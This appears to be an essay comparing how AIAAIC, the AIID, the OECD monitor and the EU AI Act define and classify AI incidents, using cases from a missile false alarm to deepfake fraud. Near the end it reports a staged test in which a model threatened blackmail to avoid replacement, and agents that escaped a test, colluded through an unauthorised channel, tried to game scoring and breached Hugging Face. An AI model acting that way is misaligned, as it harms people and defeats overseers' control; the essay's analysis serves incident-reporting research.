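| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference, concentration of power |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions, electronic waste |

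Only four of the 69 harms are physical, and many of the others are what CSET calls intangible. The environmental harms include pollution that a technology causes indirectly, so they would easily cover pollution from the gas turbines at xAI's data centre, which is hard to fit under the AIID's rules.

The taxonomy has no scale of severity. "Loss of life" is a single specific harm, and its definition runs from suicide to extinction.

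An annotator can attach several harms to one incident and marks each as actual or potential. A harm is actual if public sources explicitly state that it has occurred, and potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely to occur. Labeling each harm separately is more precise than giving the whole incident one label, because a data leak might cause an actual loss of privacy but only a potential loss of money. However, the labels still depend on what reporters wrote.

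Near misses also have no clear place. If a pedestrian has jumped out of the way of a self-driving car, she was not injured and is no longer likely to be. An annotator could mark bodily injury as potential because the car might hit someone else, but a general worry about self-driving cars would get the same label.

Between February and April 2024 the volunteers tested the taxonomy on 39 incidents from the repository and produced more than 1,000 annotations. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Abercrombie and colleagues say they expect alpha to rise as the taxonomy improves, but they don't report its value.

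Even high agreement would be hard to interpret, because the annotators had helped write the definitions and revised them from week to week to increase agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy. In a fairer test, people outside the group would apply the finished definitions to incidents that the volunteers had not used.

### The A-level algorithm

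After the government cancelled England's school-leaving exams in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set A-level grades. The algorithm combined the ranking of students within each school with the school's past results, as the Economics Observatory explains. An excellent student at a school with poor past results could therefore get a lower grade than she deserved.

The algorithm affected students unequally. According to a news report held by the AI Incident Database, students kept their teachers' estimates if fewer than five people at their school were taking the subject, and the estimates counted for more in groups of up to 15 than in larger ones. After an outcry, the government returned to the teachers' estimates on 17 August, except where the algorithm had given a higher grade. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, admitted "significant inconsistencies" and apologised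 for the "distress".

By AIAAIC's definitions this is an incident, since it was sudden, public and disruptive. An annotator might label the harms like this:

| Specific harm | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of a public service | Actual | The government admitted the inconsistencies and withdrew the grades |
| Anxiety or depression | Disputable | Williamson acknowledged distress, but the definition requires a decline in mental health |
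| Loss of opportunity | Potential | University places depended on the grades |
| Societal inequality | Potential | Students in small groups were less exposed to the algorithm |
| Loss of trust in institutions | Potential | The outcry concerned a regulator's decision |

If a newspaper later interviewed a student who had permanently lost her university place, "loss of opportunity" would change from potential to actual. People might also argue about the discrimination label, because its definition lists characteristics such as race, gender and disability, but not attending a school with poor results.

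None of the labels records whether the algorithm failed. It combined rankings with past results, as Ofqual designed it to, so it failed only if people expected it to give each student a fair grade, as most students surely did.

The case also shows the advantage of including algorithms that are not AI. The Guardian's *Ofqual's A-level algorithm* (2020) points out that the algorithm was an equation. The AIID accepted the case as incident 374, but the algorithm would probably fail CSET's test for an AI system, because CSET's annotators exclude fixed formulas. The distinction doesn't affect whether AIAAIC includes the case, and it made no difference to the students' grades.

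### Is public attention good evidence?

People can object to a system before anyone can prove it has done harm, and long before outsiders learn how it works. AIAAIC first collected what outsiders had reported, and the volunteers then built categories from those reports, an approach Abercrombie and colleagues call "outside-in". A safety engineer would more likely start with a list of weaknesses and look for events that matched. The outside-in method is better at finding harms that engineers had not thought of, but it can't identify dangers that nobody has encountered yet.

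Pownall regards the emphasis on present harms as a matter of principle. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) argue that companies talk about speculative risks to avoid responsibility for damage they are already doing. They want long-term research on existential risks to continue, as long as it doesn't overshadow urgent problems. They also complain that others confuse risks with harms. The International AI Safety Report, for example, described AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

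Their own distinction between risk and harm is not entirely clean. They define risks as negative impacts that "will occur", but many risks never materialise, and a record of harm cannot measure those. They criticise a Microsoft taxonomy for calling "inadequate fail-safes" a harm, yet AIAAIC's taxonomy includes over-reliance, an excessive belief in a system's accuracy, which is also more a cause of harm than a harm itself.

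A more serious objection is that the press decides much of what outsiders see. A tech entrepreneur who complains about a credit limit gets headlines, while many less prominent applicants may never find out that an algorithm treated them unfairly. If journalists lost interest in credit scoring, new entries about it would mostly stop, even if the scoring got worse.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has much the same problem, and it tells readers to treat its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of every known incident in the industry. A research assistant assembled much of its first collection by following links from Yampolskiy and Olsson and then reading relevant results from the first three pages of Google searches. But the AIID uses publicity mainly to find harm, while AIAAIC also treats a backlash as a reason to include a case, so AIAAIC's numbers depend more on what people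 are angry about.

The repository also gives little technical detail. Its entries name the system and give its developer, operator, purpose and type of technology. *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison of AI incident databases, lists more detailed fields for the AIID, including the AI techniques a system used and its level of autonomy. The AIID's annotators often had to guess these details or leave them blank, so the difference between the two databases is smaller in practice.

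AIAAIC's new taxonomy also leaves out causes. Abercrombie and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted categories that the public could understand and that would apply to any technology. They suggest that a later version could add causes, but warn that this would require more interpretation. They accept that a taxonomy of harms may be of limited use to system designers.

Researchers have still used the repository to study causes. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) uses 202 of its privacy and ethical incidents to identify common types of incident and the circumstances that contributed to them at each stage of a system's life. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors had earlier used its incidents to build a taxonomy of AI failures and connect them with actual harms. Anyone who wants to do the same has to read the entries and judge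 which systems failed, because the nearest label, "accuracy and reliability", is a category of risk that an editor can apply without establishing that a system failed.

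## The OECD monitor and its split between incidents and hazards

The OECD, which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, began work on AI incidents in 2020. Several governments were planning to require companies to report incidents, and the OECD wanted them to agree on terminology first. It also built a monitor, AIM, which entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. AIM uses language models to select events from news reports, while the AIID and AIAAIC use editors.

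### How the OECD arrived at its definitions

In March 2022 the OECD discussed a global incident tracker with officials, banks and technology companies in Singapore. That summer it held two workshops on a draft definition, with participants from the European Commission, the US standards agency NIST, CSET and the AIID, among others. In October 2023 its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* compared the terms in existing laws and technical standards. The OECD published its definitions in May 2024 in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*.

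Kevin Paeth, who co-wrote the AIID's papers on its definitions, did early research and drafting for the 2024 paper. McGregor and CSET's Heather Frase gave feedback. The OECD therefore knew the AIID's definition well when it worded its own differently.

The stocktaking paper begins by saying that people need common terms for the "problems or failures of AI systems" so that they can report and learn from them. But it then makes harm the starting point for a definition, because nearly every definition it reviewed did the same.

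Definitions based on failure were available. The EU's rules on medical devices count any malfunction of a device on the market as an incident, and one systems engineering standard counts any "anomalous or unexpected event". Either definition would have covered a chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose, even if the user ignores the advice.

The OECD's experts disagreed about whether violating someone's rights is a harm in itself. Some wanted to include privacy violations and discrimination even when nobody was injured or lost money. Others warned that such cases would be hard to identify because tangible harm can be difficult to demonstrate. The final definition includes such violations.

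One working draft described an incident as an event in which an AI system "[allegedly]" caused harm, with the word in square brackets. The word was gone by 2024. Read strictly, the definition now covers an event only if the harm happened, whereas an allegation is enough for the AIID. The difference is small in practice because AIM relies on news reports that the OECD does not independently check.

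The early drafts also had a separate level for near misses, events where people avoided harm through circumstance and not because of safety measures. In the OECD's example, a self-driving car on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If the car then fails to stop at a junction, the event is a near miss if it harms nobody and an incident if it harms someone.

The experts eventually merged near misses into hazards because they thought nobody could determine objectively how close an event had come to causing harm. Air accident investigators routinely make that judgement, but they have flight recorders and access to the wreckage, and someone working from a newspaper story might well struggle. The merger means that a car that misses a pedestrian by a few inches gets the same label as a car that has not yet been sold.

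Workshop participants had also worried that mandatory reporting would capture fewer near misses, since it could discourage companies from volunteering information. Wei and Heim's framework for designing reporting systems has seven dimensions, including how far a risk must have materialised and how to enforce reporting. Because these are separate choices, a government could require reports of injuries and leave near misses to a voluntary scheme.

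### Five levels and four harms

Under the 2024 definitions, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

1. injury or other harm to the health of a person or group
2. disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure
3. violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
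4. harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines the other four levels in relation to this one.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious AI hazard | A hazard that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | An event, circumstance or series of events that leads to one of the four harms |
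| Serious AI incident | An incident that causes a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights or of the laws protecting them, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts how a community or society functions and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources |

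Near misses count as hazards. So do "AI-related risks", to the extent that they could lead to incidents.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* treats the four harms broadly, placing psychological harm under health, hate speech and disinformation under rights, and a company's financial losses under property. An annex sorts harm differently, into physical, environmental, economic, reputational and psychological harm, harm to the public interest, and harm to human rights.

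The OECD leaves each country to decide what counts as "serious". It also allows smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, which is useful for harms that build up slowly. But a monitor that sorts news stories day by day will have trouble detecting these harms.

### What changed from the AIID's wording

The OECD replaced the AIID's word "implicated" with three routes to harm: development, use and malfunction.

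The 2022 drafts did not include the word "malfunction". Adding it brought failure back into the definition, but only as one way in which an AI system can lead to harm. A malfunction that harms nobody is at most a hazard. A system can also cause an incident without malfunctioning. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who gave €830,000 to scammers after deepfake videos and AI-generated images convinced her that she was in touch with Brad Pitt. The software that made the images apparently worked well, but the case can still count as an incident because the OECD's definition of use includes intentional misuse.

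The word "development" extends the definition to harm done before anyone deploys a system. The OECD gives the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. The AIID's editors would find this harder to include because they ask what an AI system did, and a system still in training has not yet done anything to the copyright holder.

The words "directly or indirectly" also loosen the causal test. The AIID's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. The OECD's definition has no such test, so people can disagree about how long the chain of causes can be. For example, if smoke from a coal plant that powers a model's training makes someone ill, the model's development has arguably led to the illness indirectly.

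The OECD's definition of an incident includes breaches of rights, which helps with cases the AIID's editors left unresolved, like the face recognition cameras at Palestinian checkpoints. That case would count as an incident if the cameras violated the right to privacy. Whether they did is still a matter of judgment, and AIM would use a language model to make it from news reports.

The AIID and the OECD treat near misses differently. If a pharmacist stops a user from taking a chatbot's dangerous dose, the AIID would probably record an incident and the OECD a hazard. If an erratic robot shuts itself down, the AIID would usually exclude it because a built-in safeguard worked. The OECD could still count this as a hazard, since the robot might plausibly hurt someone next time. The OECD's hazard category therefore suits harmless failures better than the AIID's collection of incidents does. It could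 also include a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory, if the news covers the case.

### The use of an "AI disaster" category

The OECD adapted its definition of a disaster from the United Nations and the Red Cross, which deal with floods and earthquakes. They consider whether a community can cope alone, because one that can't needs outside help. This explains why the OECD sets no minimum number of deaths. An AI system that cut off a small town's water for a month might cause a disaster there, although a large city could cope with the same number of people without water.

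The category is useful for planning a response, but it doesn't separate a local emergency from a threat to humanity. MIT's severity scale separates them a little better, since its highest level for physical harm begins at a million deaths.

It also can't contain anything until a disaster has happened. Suppose disasters occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is then

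e^(−*rt*)

Three years without a disaster would be 74% likely if the true rate were one a decade, and 97% likely if it were one a century. So a few years without one are only weak evidence about which rate is right, and even weaker evidence about a risk that grows as AI improves.

The serious hazard is the category that might give some warning of a disaster, because it covers events that could plausibly lead to one. But it also covers events that could plausibly kill one person, so a delivery robot that nearly pushes someone in front of a bus and a model that nearly helps someone release a dangerous virus would both be serious hazards. The OECD could separate such cases by adding a level for hazards that could lead to disasters. "Plausibly" would still be vague, since it could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

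Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé discuss this problem in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 OECD blog post. They write that governments usually assess a risk by estimating its probability and severity, but that many AI risks have too little history to estimate either with confidence. They suggest making society more resilient instead of relying on predictions. That seems sensible, but governments still need some idea of which dangers to prepare for, and a good record of serious hazards would help.

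Their main example is also hard to classify under the OECD's definitions. In 2026, AI agents from several companies escaped from their test environments. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach probably counts as an incident, because the agents entered another company's systems. But it was alarming because of what similar agents might do in future, which also makes it a serious hazard. AIM's method gives each event only one label, although the definitions allow an event to be both.

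### How AIM turns news into incidents and hazards

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process that the monitor (AIM) has used since November 2024. AIM previously used older machine learning techniques, and the OECD is now relabelling the entries from that period with the new method.

1. A company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events with tags such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
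2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models then classify the individual articles about each event. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so if two articles describe a hazard and one describes an incident, it becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, AIM drops it.
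4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, which AIM chooses by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
5. AIM compares the new summary with those already in the monitor and finds the ten most similar. The model then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

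The process runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier. It is fast and cheap enough to cover the world's press, which two human editors could not do, but it can fail in several ways.

The small model in step 2 processes only a summary, so if the summary omits an injury, the model may discard the event before any model has processed the articles. Later steps can remove false entries but can't recover a real incident that the first filter discarded. A story about an unfair benefits algorithm might not reach step 2 if Event Registry has not tagged it as being about AI.

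False entries are also a problem, because so few events are relevant that even a filter that is right 99% of the time may not be good enough. AIM analyses about 1,000 events a day, and the OECD gives the number that qualify as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 qualify and the models find them all, but also wrongly accept 1% of the other 990. The monitor would then gain about 10 false entries a day alongside the 10 correct ones.

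The vote in step 3 causes errors in the split between incidents and hazards. Suppose a self-driving car knocks over a cyclist. Two newspapers report the same day that the car ran a red light and that nobody seems to be hurt. A reporter from a third goes to the hospital and finds that the cyclist has a broken leg. Two articles describe a hazard and one describes an incident, so AIM would record a hazard even though the third reporter had confirmed the injury. News outlets also copy from one another, so both votes for a hazard may come from one early police statement.

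If the cyclist died a week later, articles about the death would appear after the four days had passed, and the OECD acknowledges that such late articles are likely to end up as a separate event. AIM writes the summary and severity when it first adds an event, so the original entry might never mention the death. The same collision would then appear once as a hazard and again as a fatal incident, without the link that anyone would need to work out how often hazards turn into incidents.

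The hazard label also depends heavily on how a language model interprets "could plausibly lead to". A professor's warning about AI weapons, an unexploited security flaw, and a near collision could all qualify. Like the AIID's issues, AIM's hazards can mix failures that happened with worries about the future. A small change in the model or its instructions could add or remove many hazards without any change in the world.

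According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), AIM identified reputable media by their Alexa traffic rank, which measured how many people visited a website. But a popular outlet is not necessarily accurate, and a specialist magazine with a few thousand careful readers would rank low.

The OECD now makes more modest claims about what AIM measures. The monitor's front page now has "hazards" in its title and describes the monitor as an "automated media discourse monitor", still in beta. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a 2026 OECD paper, sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This is a reasonable use of the data, since it depends on what journalists choose to cover.

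### The common reporting framework

News reports rarely contain what an engineer would want to know, so the OECD also designed a form that people could use to report incidents themselves. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible questions from four sources: the AIID, AIM, the OECD's portal for product recalls and its framework for classifying AI systems. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others they thought essential, for a total of 29.

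Only seven of the 29 items in a report are mandatory: the title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the severity, the type of harm and the AI system's relationship to the incident. The optional items include the date, the country, the system's name and version, any connection to its training data, and the steps to reproduce the incident.

The form is meant for anyone, including victims who may not know which software harmed them, so it makes sense to keep it short. But reports without a date are of little use for studying trends, and without the system's name, nobody can tell whether two reports concern the same product. The framework lets national authorities make more of the questions mandatory. They could sensibly start by requiring the date and the system's name when the company that built the system files the report.

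One optional question covers how widely the system is deployed, with choices ranging from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. The answer is a very rough measure of exposure. It can't give a failure rate, but it could show readers whether a fault appeared in a small trial or in a widely used product.

The mandatory question about the AI's relationship to the incident offers six kinds of link, and people can choose more than one.

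| Link | Example from the framework |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | A self-driving car misinterprets road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | A traffic management system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | A fraud detection system misses suspicious transactions |
| Over-reliance or intentional misuse | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment that an AI tool suggested |
| Human error | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data, and it makes incorrect predictions |
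| Failure to comply with the law | A system works as intended but breaks data protection law |

This is valuable because it makes everyone who files a report consider whether the AI failed or somebody misused it. In the AIID, that distinction is optional. "Direct cause" is the closest term to "failure", since the framework defines it as a malfunction or erroneous output that was the main reason for the incident.

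However, the categories overlap. The tool that suggested the wrong treatment is listed under over-reliance, although it also gave an erroneous output. The model with flawed training data is listed under human error, where the AI "may function as intended", although it made wrong predictions. Anyone who counted only direct causes would miss both. Yampolskiy's timeline had the same problem with design mistakes.

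The severity question works better because it lets people select several levels at once. Someone reporting the Hugging Face breach could mark it as both an incident and a serious hazard. AIM could do the same for news stories by having its models assess separately, for each event, whether harm happened and whether something worse could plausibly follow.

There has been little opportunity to test the framework so far. The OECD lists it as non-binding. In its 2023 stocktaking paper, the OECD promised that AIM would accept reports from the public, but it was still developing the process in December 2026. The monitor uses some of the framework's categories to label news stories, but a language model can't fill in the steps to reproduce an incident if the stories don't include them.

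### The EU's "serious incident"

Unlike the OECD's framework, the EU's AI Act is law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal counted near misses as serious incidents by including those that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm. The version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 dropped those words. Its definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD based its own definition of a serious incident on this one, but counts a violation of rights only if it is serious. The EU still uses the broader wording for medical devices, so a heart monitor that nearly kills a patient can be a serious incident under that law, but an AI system that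 nearly kills someone is not necessarily one under the AI Act. Even when a company reports an incident, people outside it may not learn the cause. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but as GovAI points out, the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation.

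## The same events under each definition

The AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD all define an incident by an event, a role for AI, and a link to some kind of harm. Their definitions differ on near misses, lawful uses that people object to, and events inside laboratories. The 2016 timeline differs from all three because it does not require harm and leaves out deliberate acts.

The timeline's sixteen entries show how much these differences matter. Editors would probably decide on them as follows, based on the current wording of the rules and, for AIAAIC, its 2023 definitions.

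| Event | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959: General Problem Solver fails at real problems | Out | Out | Out | A research program fell short of its name, but nobody depended on it |
| 1982: Eurisko learns to cheat | Out | Out | Out | The cheating stayed inside a research program |
| 1983: False missile warning | Incident (near harm) | Incident | Hazard | An officer dismissed the alarm, and the system may not have been AI |
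| 2010: Flash crash | Incident | Incident | Incident | Trading software disrupted the market and hurt investors |
| 2011: Phone assistant misunderstands "call me an ambulance" | Issue | Issue, if people complained | Hazard | The mistake could hurt someone in a real emergency |
| 2013: Image recognition sees objects in noise | Issue | Issue, if people complained | Hazard | Researchers found a weakness that could matter in a car |
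| 2015: Email replier writes inappropriate responses | Out | Issue, if people complained | Out | Users could ignore the suggestions |
| 2015: Factory robot kills a man | Incident | Incident | Incident | A man died, though the robot may not count as AI |
| 2015: Image tagger labels black people as gorillas | Incident | Incident | Incident | The label degraded real people |
| 2015: Filter lets adult content through | Incident | Incident | Incident | Children saw disturbing videos |
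| 2016: Reoffending software gives racist results | Incident | System or incident | Incident | Judges used the scores on real defendants |
| 2016: Video game characters get superweapons | Out | Incident | Disputable | The players lost only in a game |
| 2016: Patrol robot collides with a child | Incident | Incident | Incident | The robot hurt the child |
| 2016: Go program loses a game | Out | Out | Out | The loss put nobody at risk |
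| 2016: Self-driving car has a fatal accident | Incident | Incident | Incident | The driver died |
| 2016: Twitter chatbot becomes abusive | Incident | Incident | Incident | It posted racist abuse in public |

All three would take eight of the sixteen and reject three. They disagree at least a little about the other five.

Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, probably qualifies as an incident under the AIID's rules, but a single slur that one user coaxed out of a chatbot might not. Atherton and McGregor tell the AIID's editors that an offensive answer is not automatically an incident, and that they should look for something more, such as repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. The OECD's monitor seems to require less. In May 2025 an AI version of Darth Vader in the game *Fortnite* swore and used slurs while talking to players, and the game's maker quickly corrected it. The monitor's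 entry, OECD's *Fortnite AI Incident* (2025), treats the offensive language itself as harmful content.

The AIID has incident records for at least eight of the sixteen entries: the adult-content filter, the missile warning, the flash crash, the email replier, the factory robot, the video game, the self-driving car and Tay. The email replier and the video game would probably not qualify today.

Matching the two lists takes some care. The timeline dates the factory robot death to 2015, while the AIID dates it to July 2014. The footnote for the flash crash in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker leads to an article about the reoffending software, apparently by mistake.

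### Failures that hurt nobody

The timeline's source for the ambulance joke is a 2016 magazine article about the Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest in which programs had to interpret ambiguous sentences. The AI Incident Database (AIID) once listed the contest as an incident because even the best programs did only 3% better than chance. *Incident 21* listed "Researchers" as the system's developer and deployer, and also as the party it harmed. The editors downgraded the record to an issue in 2022, after changing their definition.

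That was sensible, because a poor contest score is more a disappointment than a harm. Under the old reasoning, Google DeepMind would have counted as the victim of the game AlphaGo lost.

The lost game seems to have no incident record of its own. *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune, treated Lee Sedol's win as a sporting upset that denied the program a clean sweep. The game does appear in the AI Incident Database, in an article about the AI failures of 2016. An expert quoted there thought Lee had found a weakness in Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. An engineer who used the same method elsewhere would want to know about that. But under the OECD's definition, the hazard would be that other use, if it could plausibly hurt someone, rather than the game.

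Eurisko's cheating in 1982 could not plausibly have led to an injury, so even the OECD's broad hazard category would probably exclude it. A program that cheats today may be able to run commands, send messages and reach other computers. The same kind of failure can become a hazard because people have given programs more to do, even if the programs are no more likely to cheat.

### The video game superweapons

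In 2016 an update to the space game *Elite: Dangerous* gave computer-controlled ships weapons that the developer, Frontier, had never designed. Players complained that the weapons were "impossibly powerful", according to *Incident 38* in the AI Incident Database. The record has 11 news reports attached and lists "Video game players" as the harmed party.

People disagree about what the AI did. The 2016 timeline credits it with designing the weapons. Williams and Yampolskiy, reviewing the AI Incident Database in 2021, wrote that it had exploited a bug to overpower human players. They counted this among their eight incidents with some malicious intent, and as one of two in which the AI itself could be seen as malicious. An early annotation in the database calls the incident an accident of negligible severity. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* reported that Frontier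 blamed "some form of networking issue" that had let the software merge the properties of different weapons.

If Frontier was right, the case hardly belongs on a list of failures of intelligence, because the AI flew the ships and fired the weapons, but a fault elsewhere in the software had created those weapons.

The case might still pass the AIID's but-for test, because the players would not have lost those fights if no AI had been flying the ships. It is more likely to fail the harm test, because Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary friction, such as a user's annoyance, and losing a spaceship in a game seems close to that. An editor could reasonably decide otherwise if players had lost something they had paid for.

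AIAAIC's definition fits much better. The event was sudden and public, and it disrupted the game so badly that Frontier removed the weapons until it had fixed the problem.

The OECD's classification would depend on what counts as harm to a community. When players used AI bots to cheat in the game *Rocket League*, the monitor's language model labelled it an incident on the grounds that the bots undermined fair competition and spoiled other players' enjoyment. The entry, OECD's *AI Bots Used for Cheating in Rocket League Competitive Matches* (2023), lists this under "harm to communities". By the same reasoning, the superweapons would qualify. But if spoiling a game is enough, faults in almost any popular product would probably count as harm to a community.

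### The false missile warning

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile from Montana, then four more. The system passed the alerts to the Soviet General Staff automatically, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether the attack was real, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The satellite system had gone into service the year before, although it was not fully ready. Ground radar could not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported a false alarm, though he was far from certain.

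The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 27* and has 27 reports on it. The entry's list of harmed or nearly harmed parties includes "All life on earth".

CSET's annotator accepted that the technology was directly linked to a near miss, but wrote "The system was not AI" and so concluded that there was no AI harm. Under CSET's earlier scheme, the same record has two types of AI failure, specification and robustness. MIT's language model classifies it under AI system safety. An earlier annotator also recorded that the Soviet early-warning system was not in the public sector, so it would be unwise to rely too heavily on any one of these labels.

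The AIID and OECD definitions don't settle whether a missile warning system counts as AI. The AIID's editors count perception, classification and pattern recognition as AI. The OECD requires a machine to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A system that turns satellite readings into a missile warning arguably meets both definitions, but on a generous reading so does a smoke alarm, which few people would call AI. AIAAIC avoids the problem by including automation of any kind.

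The event may also not qualify as a near harm. The AIID usually counts an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. Petrov's job was to judge the alerts, so one could call him a built-in safeguard that worked. Atherton and McGregor even allow an AI system to include its human operators. Read literally, these rules could exclude the event on the timeline that came closest to catastrophe.

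Petrov is better read as an outside factor. According to NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, he paused "despite protocol and pressure to act quickly", and an officer resisting protocol is hardly a designed safeguard. The editors were right to keep the case, and their guide lets them depart from its wording when applying it strictly would be less fair to the evidence. Still, a test for near misses shouldn't depend so heavily on where an editor draws the boundary of the system.

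Under the OECD's definition, it doesn't matter who stopped the harm. If the system was AI, the missile warning was a hazard, and surely a serious one, whether or not Petrov counts as part of the system. But a laboratory finding about images of noise is also a hazard, so the two fall into the same category unless someone marks the missile warning as serious.

### Fraud with software that works

The timeline and the databases treat a recent fraud and a recent laboratory test differently, but all of them would include the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

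| Case | 2016 timeline | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers use deepfakes of Brad Pitt to take €830,000 from a woman | Out | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A model attempts blackmail in a staged test | Probably in | Issue at most | Issue, if people complain | Hazard |
| AI agents leave a test and break into Hugging Face | In | Incident | Incident | Incident, and arguably a serious hazard |

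All three databases include the deepfake fraud because the use of AI led to harm, even though the software apparently worked and the scammers acted deliberately.

The databases would have classified the fraud differently if it had been interrupted. Atherton and McGregor say that an incident may begin when the deceptive material reaches its target, even before any money changes hands. If a bank clerk had stopped the woman's first transfer, the AIID's editors could have recorded a near harm. Under the OECD's definition, the attempt would be a hazard unless the deception had already harmed her in some other way.

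This disagreement over intent affects a large part of the record. According to MIT's *Incident timeline*, systems for generating images, voices and video now account for about half of the incidents reported in the AIID. Not all of these incidents are frauds, but an editor who applied the 2016 exclusion of deliberate acts would have to remove many of them.

The exclusion is also difficult to apply consistently. Williams and Yampolskiy's eight incidents with malicious intent include three in which people on social media manipulated AI into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. These very probably include YouTube Kids and Tay, which are both on the 2016 timeline. The flash crash is also doubtful because the AI Incident Database lists a trader, Navinder Sarao, among the system's alleged developers and deployers (*Incident 28*). Yampolskiy may have seen these as failures of the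 software, which they also were, since a filter that people can fool is faulty even if they fool it on purpose.

### Lawful uses that people object to

Some uses of AI are meant to hurt people and may be legal. In May 2026 the OECD's monitor added an entry about Ukraine's work with the American company Palantir, which includes using battlefield data to develop AI for intercepting drones. The summary in *Ukraine Deepens AI Defense Cooperation with Palantir* (OECD, 2026) says no AI-related harm or incidents were reported, but the explanation beneath it labels the event an incident because the AI contributes to injury, death and destruction in an active war.

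A language model wrote both passages, and they contradict each other. The label still has some basis in the OECD's definition, which includes injury that follows directly or indirectly from the use of AI and makes no exception for lawful injury. But on this reading, almost any use of AI by an army in a war is an incident, including the use of a drone interceptor to protect a hospital.

The AIID's editors would probably reject the story because it includes no specific harmful event. A strike that killed civilians after an AI system chose the target would be such an event. AIAAIC could list the technology as a system, or as an issue if people objected to it, without deciding whether the objections were justified. The story would not belong on the timeline because nothing in it failed.

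The reoffending software raises the same difficulty in peacetime, because courts may legally use such scores while critics call them racist. Atherton and McGregor say a policy concern becomes an incident when an identifiable person or group is subjected to a consequential decision. The defendants meet that condition, but would not if a university had only tested the software on old court records.

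### Misbehaviour that stays in the laboratory

AI companies publish reports, called system cards, on how they tested a new model and what they found. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails indicating that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

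The engineer did not exist, so there was nobody to harm. Under the AIID's definitions, this is an error during testing and at most an issue. AIAAIC could file it as an issue once people publicly expressed concern. The OECD could call it a hazard, since a similar model with access to real emails could plausibly blackmail a real person.

The case fits the 2016 timeline better than any of the databases. A model that is supposed to assist a company and instead threatens its staff has failed at its task, and the timeline's rules don't require a victim. The timeline excludes intentional causes, but that exclusion probably doesn't apply here. Although the testers arranged the situation on purpose, they did not tell the model to blackmail anyone.

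### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a laboratory test of how well AI agents could exploit software flaws became an event with a victim. OpenAI, which ran the test, had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

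Some of the agents had unintentionally impossible tasks. On 8 July agents began exchanging messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and many looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used the channel, and around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

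In their plans, the agents assumed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers, and they directed much of this effort at that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built it, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

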